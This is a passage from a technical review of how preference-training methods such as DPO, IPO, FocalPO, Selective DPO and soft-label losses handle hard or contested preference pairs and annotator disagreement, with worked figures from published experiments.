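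Their main results concern identity preference optimization (IPO), an alternative to DPO that ranks answers by how often they beat the others in the sample. Even when the majority preferences form a consistent ranking, changing the sample can in some cases put the best answer in any position except last. If preferences also grow stronger with distance in the ranking, IPO ranks the answers correctly under every sampling scheme, but under some conditions sampling more of the highly ranked answers widens the gaps between them. So a developer can't start with a neutral dataset and add weights later, because the frequencies in the data already act as weights wherever pairs compete.

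### Extra weight amplifies random variation

Even when a contested pair has the right target, extra weight has a cost. Suppose the model has already reached 0.7 on the phone pair, and training draws one of the ten labels at random. With probability 0.7 it draws a label for A, which pushes the gap up by 0.3, and with probability 0.3 it draws one for B, which pushes the gap down by 0.7. The average push is zero, but each individual push still moves the model. For a label share s, the variance of the push is

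$$s(1-s)^2 + (1-s)s^2 = s(1-s)$$

The variance is 0.25 for an even split, the highest possible value, 0.21 for the phone pair, with its seven-to-three split, and 0.05 for a pair with a 95% majority. So once the model has fitted its data, the contested pairs add the most random variation and, on average, contribute nothing to further learning.

A fixed weight multiplies each push, so it multiplies the variance by the square of the weight. At triple weight, the variance for the phone pair rises from 0.21 to 1.89, about 40 times that of the 95% pair at normal weight. The model's prediction then fluctuates more around its target, which also disturbs predictions on other pairs because they share parameters. A smaller learning rate or larger batches reduce the fluctuation but make training slower or more expensive. Giving the pair a third of its normal weight cuts the variance to a ninth.

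A developer who has all ten labels can avoid this source of variation by averaging them into a single soft label of 0.7 before training. Training then changes the gap in proportion to 0.7 − p, which is zero once p reaches 0.7, whatever the example's weight.

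## What happened when preference training emphasised or removed hard pairs?

Real models can't meet every training target, so researchers have run experiments to test whether hard pairs help or hurt. Most of these experiments use DPO and score the trained model on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 requests. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, and a length-controlled version corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

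### Training without the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues questioned the assumption that every correctly labelled pair is worth training on. They ranked each pair by its loss under models that had not trained on it, averaged over three random splits of the dataset. Their method, Selective DPO, then trained a fresh model on the half of the pairs with the lowest losses, from easiest to hardest.

The ranking is stable. In 40 runs with four models and different samples of the training data, the models learned 300 test pairs in much the same order. Training on UltraFeedback gave these results on AlpacaEval 2:

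| Training | Mistral-7B, win rate | Mistral-7B, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B, win rate | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 6.2% | 8.4% | 4.6% | 6.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 12.5% | 15.1% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| DPO, labels corrected by a reward model | 13.1% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 25.3% | 24.9% |

Gao and colleagues give the gain in win rate as 9–16%, but these are percentage points, so Mistral-7B's win rate more than doubled. Leaving out the hard pairs mattered much more than the order of the easy ones, since models trained on the easy pairs in random order did about as well.

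However, Mistral-7B scored only 14.5% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K after Selective DPO, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Many of the hard pairs that Selective DPO removes involve mathematics. Some of the lost points were for correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%.

Gao and colleagues tested whether wrong labels explained the harm by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset of 7,000. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that label noise was not the main cause. The result makes it unlikely that most of those labels were wrong, but a large minority could have been. If 30% were wrong, reversing every label would leave 70% wrong. The test also can't detect contested pairs, because if people were evenly split on a pair, half of them would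 reject its label whether or not it was reversed. A better test for errors is to correct only the labels that conflicted with a reward model's ranking, which raised the scores by less than one point.

Gao and colleagues' explanation is that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on growing shares of the smaller dataset, adding pairs from easiest to hardest. The model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of pairs, the 7-billion model on 71% and the 14-billion model on 81%. These results are consistent with larger models being able to learn subtler distinctions, but they come from one family of models and one dataset.

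In the three easiest pairs, the rejected answer is childishly effusive and the preferred one is plain. In one of the three hardest, the preferred answer is effusive and the rejected one is a plain "Yes". Gao and colleagues think that at least two of the three hardest pairs are labelled wrongly. A pair can therefore have a high held-out loss because it is too difficult for the model, or because its label contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data.

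### A focal loss in reverse

Another approach keeps every pair and changes the weights. Angelica Chen and colleagues had found in 2024 that DPO rarely corrects the pairs a model ranks wrongly at the start, even though it pushes hardest on them. The focal loss would push on them harder still, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, reversed it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FocalPO}} = -p^{\gamma}\log p$$

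Here p is the probability of the recorded label under the model's implicit rewards, and γ is 0.05. The added factor is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair correctly and shrinks towards zero as p approaches zero.

With labels from AI systems, Liu and colleagues' method raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral-7B. SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for answer length, reached 53.7% and 21.5%. When Liu and colleagues used the ordinary focal factor instead, the model did worse than with plain DPO.

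The experiment shows that a strong emphasis on hard pairs did harm, but it does not show what a mild one would do, because the two versions differed greatly in strength. The ordinary factor had a γ of 1, twenty times the value in the reversed one. On the pair about the sixteen-year-old's phone, with all ten labels in the data, the ordinary loss moves the training target from 0.70 to 0.62, while the reversed one moves it only to 0.72.

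Liu and colleagues describe FocalPO's weighting as a bell curve that gives the most weight to pairs with a reward gap near zero. The slope of their loss gives each label a weight of

$$p^{\gamma}(1-p)(1+\gamma\log p)$$

which works out as follows:

| Probability given to the label | Reward gap | Weight under DPO | Weight under FocalPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.6 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 10% | −2.2 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
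| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The curve is bell-shaped, but with γ at 0.05 it peaks at a gap of about −2.2, where the model clearly ranks the pair wrongly. Only a γ of about 0.42 would move the peak to zero. The loss would then have a serious flaw, because it would push the model further from any label to which it gave a probability below about 9%.

FocalPO keeps nearly all the weight that DPO gives to pairs on which the model is undecided. It mainly limits the influence of labels to which the model assigns very low probability, much as the noise-robust losses do. The model often favours one answer even when annotators disagree. If it gives 90% probability to the answer that helps the parent, FocalPO cuts the weight of each dissenting label from 0.90 to 0.71 and leaves the majority's labels almost unchanged.

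### Imitating the preferred answer

Pang and colleagues counted a pair as hard when the margin between its AI ratings was small. They sorted UltraFeedback into three bands by margin, took 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B on each set with DPO. Results got worse as the margins narrowed.

Their method, MixDPO, keeps the narrow pairs but trains on them differently. It first applies DPO to the pairs with wider margins. It then trains the model to reproduce the preferred answer in each of the 7,387 pairs with a margin below 0.5, ignoring the rejected one. On Llama-3-8B, MixDPO achieved a length-controlled win rate of 14.4%, against 9.4% for DPO, and a raw win rate of 36.7%, against 16.8%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 demanding prompts, the same model did worse than with DPO, scoring 16.6% against 20.4%.

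Pang and colleagues suggest that small-margin pairs harm DPO through likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the probability of the preferred answer. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on how much more likely the preferred answer becomes relative to the rejected one. Suppose both answers start at 10%, and training reduces the preferred answer to 2% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The loss falls because the preferred answer is now 20 times as likely as the rejected one, but most of the pair's original 20% has moved to other answers.

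Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that preference training can make a model more likely to give answers that are the opposite of what the developer wanted. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to answer a prompt with "No" instead of "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to a low of 1% on average, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

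Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the vectors a model uses to represent each answer. DPO moves the model along the difference between the preferred answer's vectors and the rejected one's. If the two are very similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remainder can point towards something unrelated or opposite. The researchers scored pairs on this similarity and removed the most similar ones, which prevented the collapse in refusals. Removing these pairs worked better than adding an imitation term to the loss.

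Imitation avoids displacement because it raises the preferred answer's probability directly. But some of Pang and colleagues' results cast doubt on displacement as the reason small-margin pairs did harm. When they applied Razin and colleagues' filter to UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate fell from DPO's 9.4% to 8.1% with 90% of the pairs kept, and to 6.2% with half kept. Three modified losses meant to prevent displacement scored below 5%. The answers in small-margin pairs were also less alike than those in wide-margin pairs when compared using a general text-embedding model, which Pang and colleagues attribute to the model's limits.

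The benefit of imitation depended on which pairs the model imitated. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5, so that the model imitated about half the dataset, cut the length-controlled win rate to 3.8%, roughly where the model had started. Swapping the narrowest tenth of the pairs with the next tenth cut the win rate to 8.7%, a little below DPO's.

Even where displacement is the problem, it depends on how similar the two answers are, not on whether people disagree about them. Instructions for reading a teenager's messages have little in common with a refusal, so the phone pair should be at fairly low risk. Two refusals that differ only in wording would be at greater risk, though people may not care much which one is chosen.

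Imitation could also suit a contested pair because it can reproduce the split among annotators. If seven of ten annotators preferred A and the data contained all ten labels, a model that fitted the data perfectly would write A 70% of the time and B 30%. If the data recorded only the majority's choice, the model would learn to write only A.

### Conflicting results

Pang and colleagues also reran Selective DPO, using GPT-4.1 as the judge, and got mixed results. On Llama-3-8B, it raised the raw win rate from DPO's 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. This suggests that much of the gain came from longer answers, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge the method tends to produce. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it did much worse than DPO, with a length-controlled rate of 3.3% against 19.5%.

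Other researchers have found that it is better to keep the hardest pairs. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) used an already aligned model to compute the implicit reward gap on each pair, then trained new models on the 10% with the smallest gaps. They counted negative gaps as the smallest, so the pairs that the aligned model ranked wrongly were selected first.

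On every dataset, reward models trained on this tenth beat those trained on a random tenth. On SHP, the Reddit preferences, they scored 70.6% on a standard test, compared with 68.8% for a random tenth and 70.1% for the whole dataset. On HH-RLHF, the corresponding scores were 70.5%, 68.0% and 71.1%. With DPO, training on the selected tenth also beat training on a random tenth on all four datasets tested, usually by one or two points.

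Qi and colleagues justify their method by the larger gradients that DPO produces when the gap is near zero. In that argument they set aside negative gaps as a sign of bad data, yet they rank pairs with negative gaps first. They also report beating Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, but they wrongly describe it as favouring pairs with large margins and low reward-model uncertainty.

*HPS* (2025), short for "hard preference sampling", uses "hard" to describe answers rather than pairs. Its loss widens the gap between the preferred answer and the highest-scoring rejected one. If answer A had won the comparison about the phone, the highest-scoring rejected answer would probably be a tactful refusal, so training would push hardest against an answer that three in ten annotators preferred.

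Some of the conflict comes from measuring different margins. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that a wide gap between a reward model's scores suggests that one answer is clearly better, while a narrow gap between the trained model's implicit rewards suggests that it hasn't learned this yet. They subtract the second from the first:

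$$M = |r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}| - |\hat r_{\text{chosen}} - \hat r_{\text{rejected}}|$$

Here r is the reward model's score and r̂ is the implicit reward. Training on the 40% of pairs with the highest M gave length-controlled win rates 2.5 and 6.2 points higher than training on a random 40% for the two models tested.

The absolute values in M protect against wrong labels. In one pair, the reward model preferred an incorrect answer by 6.2 points while the language model preferred the correct one by 5.5. With absolute values, M is only 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, but without them it would be 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7 and the pair would look extremely valuable. By this measure, the best pairs are easy for the reward model and hard for the language model, so "hard" here means that the language model hasn't learned the preference yet, not that the preference is disputed.

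Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, separated undecided pairs from pairs whose labels look wrong. They ranked the pairs in three datasets by a reward model's margin and trained a small Llama model with DPO on 2,000 pairs from each part of the ranking. People had provided the preferences in two of the datasets: TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts, and HH-RLHF. GPT-4 judged the results:

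| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Reward model strongly agrees with the label | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Reward model undecided | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Reward model strongly disagrees with the label | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |

Training on pairs that the reward model scored about equally gave somewhat worse results than training on random pairs, though with 400 test prompts the difference on TL;DR could be chance. Most of the drop in performance came from pairs whose label strongly contradicted the reward model's scores. Gao and colleagues' high-loss group would contain many of these pairs, so their results may be weaker evidence about subtle distinctions than they appear.

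Deng and colleagues also found that a model trained only on the opposed pairs fitted them as quickly as another model fitted the strong-agreement pairs. The opposed labels must therefore have been within the model's capacity, and they probably followed a pattern that conflicted with the rest of the data. Systematic errors or annotators with different priorities could have produced that pattern.

These findings are hard to reconcile with Qi and colleagues' results. When Deng and colleagues ranked HH-RLHF pairs by implicit reward gap, training on the most negative gaps gave a win rate of 32%, against 84% for random pairs. Qi and colleagues' selection starts with the same kind of pair but did better than random. The difference may be because Deng and colleagues computed the gaps with a model trained on a sample of the same dataset, so a negative gap marked a label that went against the dataset's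 usual pattern. Qi and colleagues used a model trained elsewhere, so the pairs it got wrong may have been those it could learn from. Qi and colleagues also tested their HH-RLHF selection only by training a reward model, not by DPO.

### How selection can erase one side

Selecting pairs by loss can change the training target as well as the sample weight. Imagine 1,000 requests much like the parent's, each with a label from one annotator. About 700 labels favour helping and 300 favour declining. A model that can't tell the requests apart gives helping a 70% probability on all of them, so its held-out loss is 0.36 on each label for helping and 1.20 on each label for declining.

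Dropping the half of the labels with the highest losses removes all 300 that favour declining and 200 of the rest. The remaining 500 all agree, so the training target rises from 0.7 to 1. If a developer instead keeps the 10% of labels with the smallest reward gaps, as Qi and colleagues do, all 100 remaining labels favour declining and the target falls to 0. In a larger and more varied dataset the cut-off would fall elsewhere, but the first labels removed or kept would still come from one side.

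Selective DPO would therefore treat a consistent minority's judgments much like mistakes. A developer could avoid this by collecting several labels for each request and keeping or removing them together.

### Difficulty without disagreement

None of these experiments used the label share to choose or weight pairs, and most had no human disagreement to measure:

| Study | Source of the preference labels | Measure of difficulty | Judge of the trained model |
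|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | AI ratings | Loss on held-out pairs | GPT-4 models and a reward model |
| Liu and colleagues, FocalPO | GPT-4 and a reward model | Probability given to the label | GPT-4 models |
| Pang and colleagues | AI ratings | Gap between AI ratings | GPT-4.1 |
| Qi and colleagues | People for two datasets, automated for three | Implicit reward gap | GPT-4o and a reward-model test |
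| Huang and colleagues | Reward models | Reward-model margin minus implicit margin | AI judges |
| Deng and colleagues | People for two datasets, AI for the rest | Reward-model and implicit margins | GPT-4 |

AI ratings can't show whether people would disagree about which answer in a pair is better. The datasets with human preferences come closer, but training used only one recorded winner per pair, which doesn't show how many people would have chosen the other answer.

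The scoring has a related problem. AlpacaEval 2 rewards answers that an AI judge rates highly, and the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned towards compliance when people were split over a refusal. A model that no longer reflected any of the three dissenting judgments about the phone could score higher as a result. A high win rate is good evidence that training made a model more capable or better at producing answers the judge rates highly, but it doesn't measure how the model represents people's disagreements.

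The experiments support narrower conclusions: DPO can behave badly on some hard pairs, the best selection of pairs depends on the model and the measure of difficulty, and labels that contradict the rest of a dataset can do a lot of damage. These findings concern stable training, capacity and noise. They would apply to a value conflict mainly when it involved one of those issues, for instance when a minority's labels went against the prevailing pattern.

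MultiPref would allow a more direct test, because it has four human labels for each pair. Researchers could sort its pairs separately by held-out loss and by label share, then remove or emphasise high-loss pairs on which annotators agree and low-loss pairs on which they disagree. They would then measure the trained model's win rate and whether its predictions match the label share on new pairs.

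## Can the disagreement itself be the training target?

A developer can keep the weight of a contested pair unchanged and train the model to predict how people split on it. For the request about the sixteen-year-old's phone, the right prediction is 70% for the answer that explains how to read the messages. A prediction of 95% counts as a mistake, even though most annotators preferred that answer. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proposes that reward models in general should predict the fraction of users who would prefer each answer.

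The loss is ordinary cross-entropy with the label share s in place of a single winner:

$$\mathcal{L} = -s\,\log\sigma(g) - (1-s)\,\log\sigma(-g)$$

Here g is the reward gap, from either a reward model or DPO. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, so it is minimized when σ(g) = s.

### Several ways to present the same split

A developer with ten labels for the phone pair can average them into one soft label of 0.7. Listing the ten labels as separate examples gives the same target, but the pair then counts ten times, while a pair with three annotators counts only three times. A third option is to show the model one label on each pass through the data, either drawn at random or taken from the ten in a fixed rotation.

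Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared these options on CIFAR-10H, which adds about 50 human judgments to each of 10,000 small photographs. They prove that randomly drawn labels give the same loss on average as soft labels. The experiments agree:

| Training labels | Loss against the human label shares | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 85.7% |
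| Label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% |
| Soft labels | 0.510 | 86.9% |
| A new random label on each pass | 0.505 | 87.0% |

Cycling through the votes scored 0.494 in a smaller set of runs. Label smoothing achieved about half the improvement over majority voting, and the rest probably came from information about which photographs people disagree on.

The researchers then simulated datasets with fewer votes. With five votes per photograph, the loss was 0.586 for soft labels and 0.560 for random ones. With ten votes, it was 0.579 for soft labels, 0.549 for random ones and 0.537 for cycling. Showing one label at a time did better in all 12 comparisons, but with only five runs per setting, none of the differences is statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The soft-label loss also rose from 0.539 with 25 votes to 0.563 with 50, when more votes should have lowered it, so chance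 variation between runs is nearly as large as the effect. If the effect is real, it may be because a network can memorise a soft label based on five votes, including its sampling error, more easily than a label that keeps changing.

When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew a random label and kept it for 50 passes, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669, most of the way to the result for majority voting. A preference dataset with one annotator per pair is similar, because each label stays the same throughout training.

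### Better calibration, similar accuracy

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested soft labels on three datasets. ChaosNLI has 100 judgments per item on whether one sentence follows from another. POPQUORN has about seven ratings of politeness per text. The third is a selection from CIFAR-10H with extra images that people disagree about.

The researchers measured Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far a model's loss exceeds the lowest loss possible given the annotators' disagreement. It is zero when the model's predicted probabilities match the label shares exactly. If a model gave 95% probability to an answer that received 70% of the labels, its KL divergence would be 0.32.

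| Dataset | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| POPQUORN | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10H, selected images | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

These figures work out at reductions in KL divergence of 13%, 16% and 32%, an average of 20%, although Singh and colleagues give the average as 32%. The improvement is consistent, but the soft-label models were still far from matching people. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is weak for a dataset with 100 judgments per item. Reward models also have difficulty predicting which new pairs people will disagree about.

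Some of the benefit that researchers credit to soft labels may come from correcting wrong labels, since collecting more judgments both produces soft labels and corrects wrong ones. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects. They collected about six judgments per image for handwritten digits and for computer-generated blends of two digits. The new judgments changed the most common label for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the blends.

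The researchers then compared soft labels with majority labels from the same annotators, so both sets of labels included the corrections. On handwritten digits that divided the annotators, soft labels weighted by the annotators' confidence still raised accuracy by one to four percentage points. Pavlovic and colleagues think the larger benefits are better calibration on difficult images and more consistent results between training runs.

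### How well a few votes measure a split

The main objection to label shares as targets is that a handful of annotators measures them badly. If 70% of the population would prefer the answer that helps the parent, random samples of three and ten people would give these results:

| Result | Three annotators | Ten annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers helping | 34% | 3% |
| Most, but not all, prefer helping | 44% | 82% |
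| Even split | Impossible | 10% |
| Most or all prefer declining | 22% | 5% |

Three annotators would therefore agree unanimously on a contested pair more than a third of the time, and their majority would differ from the population's more than a fifth of the time. Inferring the population's split from their votes is also uncertain. If every split is equally likely before anyone votes, a seven-to-three result leaves a 95% probability that between 39% and 89% of the population prefers the winning answer. That range is 19% to 93% after a two-to-one result and 40% to 99% after three unanimous votes, so even when all three annotators agree, most people could still prefer the other answer.

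How much this matters depends on whether the model generalises across requests or memorises each pair. If it treats two requests alike, an overestimate of s on one pair offsets an equal underestimate on the other in the loss above. Across 1,000 requests like the parent's, with three labels each, the pooled share would typically be within one percentage point of the population's. A model that memorises each pair doesn't benefit from this averaging.

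A developer who processes the votes before pooling them also changes the target. If the developer takes a majority vote among three annotators on each of the 1,000 requests, about 78% of the resulting labels will favour helping, so the shared target will be 0.78 instead of 0.70.

### Votes in preference optimization

*VPO* (2024), short for vote-based preference optimization, describes a way to use vote counts while allowing for their uncertainty. It replaces s in the loss with a Bayesian estimate of the label share, which starts from a prior assumption and moves towards the observed share as votes accumulate. If the prior treats all shares as equally likely, v₁ votes for the first answer and v₂ for the second give an estimate of

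$$\hat{s} = \frac{v_1 + 1}{v_1 + v_2 + 2}$$

Three unanimous votes give a target of 0.8, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. Ordinary DPO would keep widening the gap. This softening varies from pair to pair, unlike the fixed smoothing in conservative DPO. In the IPO version, the target gap is proportional to the strength of the preference. With this prior, it would be 60% of the maximum after three unanimous votes and a third for the phone pair.

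The estimate gives an answer a target of 2/3 both when it receives the only vote and when it wins seven votes to three. Training on the estimate alone therefore treats the two pairs identically, even though the first might be completely uncontroversial and there is good evidence that people disagree about the second.

Other methods use the label share without making it the target. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes replacing each answer's probability in the DPO loss with a weighted geometric average of both answers' probabilities, using the label share as the weight. Most terms cancel, leaving

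$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\bigl((2s-1)\,g\bigr)$$

For the phone pair, this multiplies the reward gap by 0.4. An evenly split pair has a multiplier of zero and no effect on training. But for any share above one half, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training still pushes toward certainty in the majority's answer. The label share acts as a lower sample weight, so this method is closer to discounting contested pairs than to training on the disagreement.

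It nevertheless worked better in the paper's tests of generated answers than losses that mix the two possible labels, such as the soft-label loss. Those losses fitted the label shares much more closely. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. The finding matters particularly for DPO because the same network predicts the split and writes the answers. The target that best describes people's views may not produce the highest-scoring answers.

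### Votes from a language model

Padmakumar and colleagues had only one human label per pair for training, so they sampled ten votes on each pair from the language model Llama-3 70B. They turned the votes into a margin m, from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous choice, and trained a reward model on the loss −log σ(g − m), where g is the recorded winner's reward minus the other response's. When g is zero, the gradient with respect to g has size 0.73 for a unanimous pair and 0.50 for an evenly split one. This too changes the strength of training but not the target, because each pair still has a single recorded winner and the model is still trained toward certainty that it is better.

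On questions with several acceptable answers, the reward model's correlation with people's judgments rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On questions with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The judgments came from three annotators who estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, so the correlation measures how well the model matches people's guesses about disagreement. The test had only 150 pairs, and the gain is small enough that it may be due to chance.

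Ten votes from one language model show how uncertain that model is, which may not resemble how ten people differ. *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* (2026) describes a comparison by Inoshita and colleagues in which language models reliably identified the most common emotion label for a text but didn't reproduce the pattern of human disagreement. Pavlovic and colleagues similarly found that, on the blended digits, networks easily fitted model-generated soft labels, but their uncertainty then didn't match that of human annotators.

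### Five ways of handling disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report the most direct experiment on alignment training. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five AI answers for toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness, sensitivity and stereotyping on a five-point scale, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The test of disagreement used only the 5,475 toxicity ratings, which covered 1,761 answers, or about three ratings per answer.

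The researchers combined the ratings in five ways, turned each version into preference pairs, and used DPO to train seven open models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. Compared with the untrained versions, average toxicity fell by these amounts:

| Ratings used | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
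| The majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rating chosen at random | 0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, noting that keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority voting. But the versions also differ in how much data they keep. Ratings varied on about 85% of the answers, so the version requiring full agreement would keep only about 260 of the 1,761, and its poor result could simply reflect a lack of data. The version with every rating had about three times as many ratings as the versions with one rating per answer, and Ali and colleagues don't report how many preference pairs each version produced.

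Averages, majority ratings and random ratings are easier to compare, since each leaves one rating per answer. Averaging did much better than the other two, and nearly as well as keeping every rating. But an average hides disagreement, because ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3.

The majority vote was also unusually weak. Three people choosing among five options will often all choose differently, and the researchers broke ties at random. The "majority" on those answers was one person's rating, which would explain why majority voting did little better than a random choice.

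A simpler explanation for the pattern is that averages are less noisy and more finely graded than single ratings. Consistent with this, when the researchers ran a separate test that kept every rater but reduced the five-point scale to two options, toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242. The experiment is good evidence against throwing ratings away, but it only weakly supports the idea that the disagreement in them helps.

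It also doesn't show whether any of the models learned how people were split. Lower toxicity is a different goal, and a model might achieve it by refusing every request. All the prompts concerned gender, many came from collections designed to provoke harmful answers, and the starting models had few or no safety restrictions. GPT-4o-mini's scores seem reasonable for this purpose, since they agreed with two human experts about 85% of the time on 50 answers.

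Some of the disagreement was systematic. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were about 18% lower than women's, and models trained on women's ratings produced answers that scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. That difference is less than half the gap between models trained on every rating and models trained on the majority vote, so how the ratings were combined affected the models more than the raters' gender did.

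### Scores with a spread

A label share describes a pair, and doesn't show whether either answer is divisive on its own. The bell-curve reward model of Zhang and colleagues addresses this by giving each answer a mean μ and a spread τ. The predicted label share is then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\tau_A^2+\tau_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a value. A share of 0.7 requires the fraction to be 0.52. The means could be 0.52 apart with a combined spread of 1, or 5.2 apart with a combined spread of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that multiplying all the means and spreads in a model by the same number leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore can't set the size of the spreads. A single pair is even less informative, because one label share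 has to determine two means and two spreads.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, the fixed cut-offs between ties, slight preferences and significant ones gave the scores a scale. The remedy in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* is to also ask whether each answer's quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 80% of judgments put an answer above the low threshold and 20% put it above the high one, its mean must be 0 and its spread 1.19. If 99% put another answer above the low threshold and 1% above the high one, its mean is also 0, but its spread is only 0.43. People disagree about the first answer, while nearly everyone finds the second mediocre.

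In the experiments, however, another reward model or AI judges supplied the threshold labels, so the spread need not reflect how much people disagree about an answer. After training on MultiPref, a version with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.7% for a soft-label Bradley-Terry model and 73.2% for a bell-curve model without thresholds. On PPE-P, a test built from human preferences, it scored 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for the soft-label model. After training on HelpSteer3 or PersonalLLM, it did slightly better than the soft-label model on PPE-P. Much of the RewardBench gain may come from the stronger DeepSeek model's judgments of quality rather than from the spread.

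### Scores with several peaks

A bell curve also has the wrong shape for some disagreements. For the phone pair, where seven annotators give the helping answer a 9 and three give it a 2, a fitted bell curve would peak at 6.9, a score nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that can represent both groups. It is a diffusion model, the type of system behind many image generators, which turns random noise into a plausible output in small steps. Here the output is a score, and the request and the answer guide the steps. Running the model 32 times on the same answer gives 32 scores, which can form separate clusters.

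Wang and colleagues trained one version of the diffusion model on 569,000 rated examples and compared its scores with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every answer. For correctness, the model did better than the baseline on this measure but slightly worse on two others.

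The scores formed separate clusters for 38% of answers whose helpfulness ratings were within one point of each other, and for 63% of answers with both low and high ratings. The model therefore responds to disagreement, but it also predicts divided opinion for more than a third of the answers that people largely agree on. The human ratings are also an imperfect standard, because with only three to five per answer, gaps between them can appear by chance.

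Pairwise labels contain less information than ratings. For data without ratings, Wang and colleagues gave every preferred answer a score above zero and every rejected answer a score the same distance below zero, always one point apart. If the data included all ten labels for the phone pair, the helping answer would have the high score seven times and the low score three times, and the model could in principle learn two peaks of the right relative size. The distance between the peaks would still be arbitrary, and it would be the same for a bitter dispute as for a mild difference in taste. If each pair had only one label, the model could learn two peaks only from contradictory labels on similar requests.

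Reinforcement learning then needs a single number for each answer. Wang and colleagues use the average, so training treats the helping answer, with its seven 9s and three 2s, like one that all ten annotators rate 6.9. When choosing among several candidate answers, they also tried subtracting 0.4 times the standard deviation from the average, which slightly improved the choices on every test. That rule lowers the helping answer's score to about 5.6 and leaves the other at 6.9, so it favors the answer that everyone finds acceptable over the one that most people love.

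## Whose view wins once the model is optimised, and can a minority view be protected?

For the phone pair, seven of ten annotators chose answer A, which explains how to read the child's messages, so a reward model that gives A a 70% chance of being preferred is exactly right. A language model trained on that reward can still write A almost every time. Users see only what the assistant writes, so the step from the reward model's prediction to the assistant's answer matters as much as the choice of loss.

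### From a reward gap to behaviour

With a penalty of strength β for leaving the starting model, the best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), as in the derivation of DPO. Dividing the result for A by the result for B gives the odds that the model writes A:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

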